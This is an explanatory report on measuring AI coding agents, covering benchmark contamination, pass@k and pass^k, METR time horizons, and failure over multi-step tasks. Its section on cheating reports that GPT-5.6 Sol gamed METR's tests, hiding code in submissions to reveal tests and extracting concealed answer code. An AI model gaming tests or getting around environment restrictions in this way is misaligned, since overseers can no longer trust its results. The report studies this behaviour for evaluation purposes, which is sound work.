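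None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on ProgramBench in May 2026 solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. By the middle of the year, no model had fully rebuilt a program. The first result for Claude Fable 5 does not measure that model's ability, because *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that its safeguards sent every ProgramBench task to a weaker model.

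The source code of these programs is public, and much of it is well known. If memory were enough, SQLite should be one of the easier tasks. To test whether agents were reciting remembered code, Yang and colleagues also made them write in a different language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. The fall is consistent with the Claude models relying on remembered code. The GPT models' scores probably rose because the rule pushed many agents towards Python, which may suit them better.

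Agents can rebuild some large programs, despite the zeros on ProgramBench. On MirrorCode, a similar benchmark run by Epoch AI, the same Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. This took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. On ProgramBench, Opus's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program and never reached the six-hour limit. The tasks and grading differ, but the ProgramBench results don't show what Opus could do if it worked longer on each program.

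Epoch AI also screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation was not the main reason for the results but may have contributed.

### Holding difficulty fixed

In any comparison between an older and a newer set of tasks, a lower score on the newer set may mean that the models remembered the older tasks, or only that the newer tasks are harder.

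*BenchChecker* (2026) partly avoids this by staying within one benchmark and removing the tasks it identifies as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading entries on Verified then fall by up to 11.8% of their value. On Multi-SWE-bench, which uses other programming languages, they fall by up to 55.9%, although those entries used older models. The average loss there is about 20% on easy tasks and 40% on medium ones, so memory seems to matter more on harder tasks. But the remaining tasks may differ from the removed ones in other ways, for instance because famous bugs in popular projects tend to have clearer reports.

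*Schrödinger's Code Repository* has the better design because it keeps the same tasks and disguises the code. A program replaces the project's own names with invented ones in everything the agent sees. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program also rewords the issue, reorders functions within the relevant files and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The bug remains, and the repair must pass the original tests. Chen and colleagues ran each task under three disguises and averaged the results.

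| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points | Extra actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 81% |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked data. In the other three models, changing the names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. For the two models the researchers analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into navigating the code. On one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the changed ones, and produced the same patch both times.

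Invented names could make the job harder for anyone, because a newcomer can tell something about what the code does from the name `QuerySet`, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that are more recent than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and its number of actions rose by 8% instead of 76%. This supports the memory explanation but is not conclusive, because a loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

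The disguise probably doesn't remove all the help from memory, either. A model that remembers how Django fixed a problem can apply the same idea once it finds the right place, even if the names have changed. So the drops of 6 to 14 points reflect the loss of a familiar-looking codebase more than the loss of a remembered answer.

### How much novelty explains

Familiarity seems to add roughly 5 to 15 points on Verified for models about as strong as those tested this way. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely solves, worth six points, fit that range. Nobody has published the same measurement for the models that now score above 95%. They may have memorized more, but they may also depend less on memory, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, which explored the most, lost the fewest points. A loss of 15 points would still leave Claude Opus 5 above 80%. Contamination makes the top of the Verified leaderboard useless for ranking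 models, but it does not account for the climb from 2%.

Novelty accounts for less of agents' failure than the low scores on new benchmarks suggest. Agents solve over 70% of DeepSWE's tasks without having seen the solutions, but have failed to rebuild programs whose source code they had very probably read. In the best like-for-like comparisons, scores fall by 10 to 16 points on private code, and some of that drop may be because the tasks are harder.

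The evidence is thinnest for unfamiliar kinds of problem, since nearly all of these benchmarks set ordinary engineering work. Outside software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an agent explores an unknown environment and solves problems there. The same model had already helped to settle long-open questions in mathematics, where no known method existed. Neither result guarantees similar performance on an unfamiliar codebase, but together they rule out the general claim that models succeed only at what they have seen before. It is reasonable to expect attack agents to perform somewhat worse on real networks that are new to them, but the software evidence suggests a drop closer to 15 points than to total failure.

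## How reliability is measured

An agent is *capable* of a task if it succeeds at least once in a reasonable number of runs, and *reliable* if it succeeds nearly every time. A 15-point drop in an agent's solve rate can come from a loss of capability, where the agent can no longer solve some tasks at all, or from a loss of reliability, where it still solves them but less often.

Whether reliability or capability matters depends on the user. A company that lets an agent change its payment system overnight, with nobody checking, needs the agent to be reliable. Capability is enough for someone who can run the agent many times and recognise a success. Attackers can often do this, although a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

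### Solve rate, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a chance p of solving a particular task in one run, and every run starts afresh. Two measures describe what happens over k runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (pass@4) and a 41% chance of solving it all four times (pass^4). Testers average each measure over all the tasks in a benchmark. With a single attempt (k = 1), both measures equal the solve rate.

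Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate the two measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent solves a task in three runs out of six, for instance, those six runs form 15 possible pairs. Three of the pairs contain only successes and three contain only failures. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 3/15, or 20%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 12/15, or 80%. In general, with c successes in n runs and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are:

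pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A solve rate alone doesn't determine either measure. For example, two agents could both have a solve rate of 50% on the same ten tasks. The "specialist" always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. The "gambler" has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Agent | Solve rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
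| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gambler | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Rerunning an agent that succeeds and fails on the same tasks every time is a waste of money. If an agent's success on each task varies from run to run, four runs can solve nearly every task, provided that somebody can identify the runs that worked. However, such an agent is too unreliable to do an important job unsupervised.

### Why repeated runs are not tosses of one coin

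On hard software tasks, real agents succeed much more often on some tasks than on others, though they don't solve exactly the same ones every time. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran nine models four times each on 69 tasks. Each task is a chain of dependent requests that an agent must complete without a single failure. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest solve rate, 18.5%. If it had the same chance on every task, its pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs, would be 1 − 0.815⁴, or about 56%. The observed figure was 31.9%, which lies between that and the 18.5% expected if it solved the same tasks on every run.

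Opus solved 22 tasks at least once, fewer than the roughly 39 that the equal-chance calculation predicts. It succeeded in 51 of its 88 runs on those 22 tasks (58%) and in none of its 188 runs on the other 47. The 58% slightly overstates how reliably Opus completes tasks it can solve, because the group excludes any such task that it failed four times by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't report pass^4, but the totals imply that Opus solved at most nine tasks (13%) in all four runs.

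The ranking of two other models in the same experiment reverses depending on the measure. Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 tasks at least once and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17, a difference too small to mean much. But Fable had 49 successful runs and Gemini only 28. On this evidence, the two are about equally capable, but Fable is much more reliable.

The arithmetic behind this is simplest for two runs. Let s be the average chance of success across all tasks, and let v be the variance of those chances, a measure of how much the tasks differ from one another. Then:

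pass^2 = s² + v

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − s)² − v

If all tasks are alike, v is zero and the coin-toss formulas hold. The more the tasks differ, the more strongly a success or failure on one run predicts the same result on another run of that task. Calculating pass@k from the solve rate alone therefore overestimates how much retrying helps and underestimates how often the agent can repeat a success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expected GPT-5 to succeed half the time on tasks close to this length. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on each task, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result every time over six runs.

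Some tasks in the "never" group may be faulty, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and Pro, and the agent won't solve those however many times it tries. Others may need knowledge or an idea that the model doesn't have. In either case, a 50% failure rate on a group of tasks does not mean that the agent fails half the time on each task a user gives it.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, a measure known as pass^5. The test consists of analyst work with spreadsheets and reports, so the result is weak evidence about software tasks, but it illustrates how to read a pass^5 score. The model's average solve rate across attempts could be as low as 62.5%, if it never got any of the other questions right, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each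 of them right four times out of five.

### From human times to a time horizon

A 50% solve rate on a benchmark of ten-minute repairs is not directly comparable to a 50% solve rate on a benchmark of week-long projects. METR's *time horizon* puts tasks of different lengths on one scale by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it.

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can with much the same instructions and tools as the agents get. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which suits quantities that vary by multiples (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or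 times from its own quality checks. The people it hires start each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

The agent then attempts each task six times, within token and time limits, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. (A METR analysis from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number of attempts.) How long the agent takes doesn't affect the result. A model with a 16-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for 16 hours on any task, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than a person would.

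Finally, METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fitting procedure chooses h and b for each agent to make its observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that variants of one problem don't dominate the fit.

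The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

An agent with an h of 16 hours and a b of 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, because 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25 and a quarter of 16 hours is 4 hours. Its 99% horizon is only about 10 minutes, because 1/0.99 − 1 is 1/99. The 16-hour and 4-hour figures are close to those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates that the model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours off METR's chart.

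### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons and nothing higher. The 10 minutes in the example is an extrapolation of the curve, and it depends heavily on the slope:

| Success rate | Horizon if b = 0.7 | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |

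Three agents with the same 50% horizon could thus have 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than 30.

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 300 different tasks without a failure. A tester would therefore need an agent to solve about 300 tasks of similar length, with no failures, to be fairly sure that its failure rate at that length is below 1%. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. METR also points out that faulty tasks are an obstacle. If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon will come out as zero.

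Even the 50% horizon can shift unexpectedly with results on short tasks. In the March 2026 analysis, METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's record, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR also tried about ten other reasonable ways to fit the data, which for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

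The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The illustrative 99% horizon of 10 minutes falls in the middle of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a tiny change in an agent's reliability could move its horizon from one end of the range to the other.

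METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds that 50% is a low standard, that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. These positions are compatible, because a 99% horizon could double as often as the 50% horizon and still be a hundred times shorter. But these data don't show that agents are stuck at low reliability, since the 80% horizon has also been rising.

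### METR's measurements and their margins

In early 2026, METR moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% as a result, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

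| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction to a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR obtains the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means it draws many random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and repeats the fit on each sample. A wide interval means that the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

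The intervals have become very wide because the best models now fail very few of the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take more than 30. Estimating the curve's midpoint requires both successes and failures, and with so few long tasks, one or two results can move it by hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are guesses. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the Opus 4.6 estimate as "extremely noisy."

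A handful of tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine, partly because the model is good at this type of task in general.

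*How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the conclusions people draw from METR's chart, notes that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the few two- to four-hour tasks, most of which were security contests. The task descriptions were public, and many tasks covered skills that AI companies were training for anyway, so a company could have raised its model's horizon considerably by improving on a few kinds of problem. The essay also suggests that the logistic fit may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves also give an exponential trend, and that the trend comes from raw scores that rise steadily on tasks whose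 lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. In METR's original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the new suite, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. They also rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. METR's own analysis found a possible error in the other direction, since some tasks are at the long end of the suite only because somebody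 overestimated how long they take. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Errors of this size hardly matter for judging whether agents are improving, but they matter a great deal for judging whether a particular model can do a particular two-day job.

### How cheating changes the result

A run can also pass without the agent doing the task. METR defines *cheating* as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Researchers also call this reward hacking. Remembering a solution from training doesn't count as cheating.

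METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. It normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. This had limited effect on the horizon for most models, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

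| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because of missing data. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks, so almost nothing limited how far the curve could extend. Counting the cheating as success has a similar effect, because it removes most of the failures on long tasks that would keep the curve lower.

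None of the three treatments is right, because testers can't tell from a run with cheating whether the agent could have done the task honestly. If they count the run as a failure or a success, they are assuming an answer. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the harness instructions affect how often models cheat, so another tester might see a different rate from the same model.

METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It relied instead on other evidence, mainly benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had seen confidential material, but METR says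 the review didn't change its conclusions.

In software tests, an agent fails if it gets around the restrictions of its environment to reach hidden files, but an attacker would want it to do exactly that. A low horizon that results from such cheating is therefore no reason to think the same model would be less capable in a break-in.

### Longer tasks and real work

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success is a matter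 of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Those results concern work that no program can grade. Even for coding, METR's tasks have clearer instructions and a more definite end than most jobs. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) covers how OpenAI's researchers use agents, where requests are as vague and as mixed up with other work as real requests tend to be. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours (up from 23% in March) and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours (up from 13%).

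A logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but Naam's more detailed analysis of the OpenAI data gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon inside Google is about nine minutes. Naam's projected horizons for current models on METR's scale are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

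Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam's benchmark figures are projections from a general index of AI ability, not measurements of the models in use. METR also measures a task's length by how long newcomers take, but an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, so the same task may count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI. Dividing by ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, which untidy requests could well explain.

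OpenAI's figures also vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code to run finished models. An engineer deciding how far to trust an agent with a job would learn more from its record on similar jobs than from its time horizon.

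## Why success falls over a chain of dependent steps

An agent that passes most single requests can still fail most projects made up of several requests. Chains of software tasks fail more often than single steps, but far less often than they would if the risk of failure at each step simply compounded. Compounding is the usual explanation for failure on these projects, and the same reasoning suggests that an attack agent, which has to get through many stages in a row, will usually fail at one of them.

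### The arithmetic of compounding

The argument has four premises:

- The task consists of n steps, and the agent has to complete all of them.
- Each step succeeds with the same chance, p.
- The steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds on another.
- The agent never repairs a failed step.

The chance of completing the whole task is then pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 90% per step, the figures are 35% and 0.003%.

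Under the same formula, small gains in reliability per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. If the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, the agent can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. So if the formula describes a real limit on today's agents, that limit should rise quickly as models improve.

### A half-life for agents

It is often unclear how many steps a task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task's length in human working time, as METR does. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

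chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's *half-life*, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether one counts an hour's work as one step or as six steps of ten minutes.

On this model, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

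The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two, but its predictions for high reliability were too optimistic. It implies that an agent's 50% horizon is about three times as long as its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 50% horizons that are four to six times as long.

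In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, a, to the half-life formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^a)

When a is 1, this is the half-life model. When a is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two versions give very different predictions:

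| | Constant failure rate (a = 1) | Falling failure rate (a = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

With the falling rate, predicted success is lower on short tasks and much higher on very long ones. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better still, but its estimate of the task length agents can complete with 99% reliability is about 20 times as long as this formula's. Ord concludes that nobody knows what that length is.

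### Why the curve can mislead

An agent's failure rate may seem to fall during a task only because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on one kind of task and one hour on another, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. The agent will solve about 75% of the one-hour tasks, 47% of the ten-hour tasks and 44% of the 20-hour tasks. Its success rate drops steeply and then levels off, although the failure rate within each task is constant. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the long tasks of the hard kind, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

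Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this type, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a two-hour task twice as a four-hour task once. The four-hour task is easier than the two shorter runs if the rate falls as the agent works, and harder if it rises.

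When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The strongest models were typically about as likely to pass a task twice as to pass one task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. That suggests a rising failure rate, as one would expect if mistakes pile up, but long tasks may also contain harder work per hour of human time. The result is also fragile, because it holds for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's larger data set but for none of them when Zhao includes only the tasks on which METR had timed people. To settle the question, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

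### Multi-step SWE

Benchmarks that grade a long project step by step come closer to such a test. Multi-step SWE, which Zeng and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 69 tasks and 574 steps, with 5 to 15 steps per task and an average of 8.3. Each step is a complete engineering request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it to versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5.

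The agent starts each step from the code it left at the end of the previous one, never from a reference solution. Hidden tests check the new requirements and, in most tasks, everything from earlier steps that should still work. An old bug can therefore make a new step fail even if the new work is perfect. The task continues after a failed step, and the agent may fix the fault later, but the step still counts as failed, so the run can no longer count as solving the task.

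The tasks belong to four families:

| Family | Tasks | Average steps | What each step requires | Solve rate, all models | Best model's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | 6.3 | Speed up part of an existing library without changing its output | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| Migration | 13 | 8.5 | Move an old program to newer underlying software without changing its behaviour | 13.9% | 19.2% |
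| Feature implementation | 18 | 10.8 | Add the features of a later release of a real project | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | 7.8 | Make a program written from scratch follow the next version of a standard | 2.9% | 8.8% |

The number of steps explains little of the difference. Version upgrades have fewer steps than migrations on average, yet agents solve them about a fifth as often. Version upgrades begin with an empty workspace, and the first step can be very large. The reference solution for the first step of the PHP task is a PHP interpreter with about 37,000 lines of code. In 88% of failed optimisation steps, by contrast, the code produced the correct output but wasn't faster than the reference solution.

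The last column below shows the share of tasks each of the nine models would solve if its chance of passing each step were always its average, independent of the other steps. The calculation uses the actual number of steps in each task.

| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 0.9% |
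| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | under 0.1% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |

No model solved 38 of the 69 tasks in any of its four runs. Some of those tasks may contain unfair tests, and the chance of this rises with the number of steps in a task. If 2% of steps had a test that no correct solution could pass, about 15% of tasks would be unsolvable, and if 5% did, about 35% would be. Zeng and colleagues took more care to avoid unfair tests than the creators of SWE-bench did. They based the instructions and tests for each step on the same outside material, such as a published standard, and had experienced engineers review every task twice. They acknowledge that some faults may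 remain.

### Why the steps are not independent

If steps succeed independently, Claude Opus 5.5's chance of completing a task is roughly its 56.8% per-step success rate raised to the power of 8.3, the average number of steps, or about 1%. The table's 2.1% is more accurate because it accounts for short tasks, which are much easier to complete by luck. But the independence assumption fits the results very poorly, since it predicts about six solved runs out of 276 and Opus had 51.

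For example, in one task the agent writes software that executes programs on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates that software for 13 successive changes to Ethereum's rules. Between 3 and 16 of the 36 runs passed each of the 14 steps. If the steps were independent, a run would have had about one chance in 30 million of passing them all, but three runs did. Only three runs passed the hardest step, the second-to-last, so they must be the same three that passed every step.

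Across all models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a pass and 14.1% of the time after a failure. If only the previous step's result affected the next, and runs passed their first step 41% of the time (the share of steps passed in the first fifth of a task), about 4.5% of runs would solve their task. The actual share was 8.7%, so some runs must have a lasting advantage, either because the model is stronger or because the task suits it.

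Two things could explain the link between one step's result and the next. The first is that failures *cluster by task*. How much a model knows about cryptography affects how many steps of a cryptography task it passes, even if no step affects another. The second is that errors *carry over*. A bad design or an unnoticed bug in step 2 makes steps 3 to 8 harder, or directly causes their tests to fail.

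Two imaginary agents show how hard it is to distinguish the effect of varying task difficulty from the effect of earlier failures on later steps. Both attempt eight-step tasks. For the first agent, 30% of tasks are easy. It passes 95% of the steps in those tasks and 40% in the rest, and its failures never affect later steps. For the second agent, all tasks are equally hard. It passes 82% of steps that come first or follow a pass, but only 14% of steps that follow a failure.

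| Agent | Steps passed | Tasks solved | Solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures cluster by task | 56.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Errors carry over | 58% | 20% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |

The first two columns fit both explanations. The last column shows that carry-over alone can't explain the results, because an agent that found all tasks equally hard would solve many more of them at least once. But clustering doesn't rule out carry-over, since Opus may fail most of the steps in a difficult task because it made a mistake early on.

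It is also unclear why agents do worse later in a task. The share of runs that have passed every step so far drops from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last, with the sharpest fall between the first fifth and the second. The share of steps passed, regardless of results on earlier steps, falls from 40.7% to 27.8%. Later steps could be inherently harder, or the agents' own earlier code could have made them harder. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same steps with correct code for all the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues list this test as future work.

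### Starting each step from clean code

Two other benchmarks from 2026 include such a test. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 227 steps. In the chained version, an agent builds on its own code and earns credit for a step if any of its four attempts reaches and passes it. In the clean-start version, the agent starts from the reference solution to all earlier steps and has one attempt at the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0% in the chained version and 76.7% in the clean-start version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest clean-start score, 78.9%, but came third in the chained version with 44.0%.

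Later steps were no harder in themselves. Averaged over all agents, the clean-start success rate stayed between 52% and 57% from step 3 to step 8, while the chained rate fell from 46.7% on step 1 to 21.3% on step 5. When agents started from clean code, they solved 57% of the steps they had failed in the chained version. On step 1, where both versions start from the same state, they solved 15% of the steps they had failed, which gives a rough estimate of how much of this improvement is due to luck.

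However, part of the gap comes from the scoring. An attempt ends at its first failure, and all later steps count as failed although the agent never tried them. Suppose an agent's own code were always as good as the reference solution and it passed each step 55% of the time, independently. It would pass five steps in a row in 5% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in four attempts about 19% of the time. That is close to the observed 21.3%, even though no errors carry over in this example. The calculation is rough because agents and tasks differ, but it shows that the gap alone doesn't prove that agents damage their own code.

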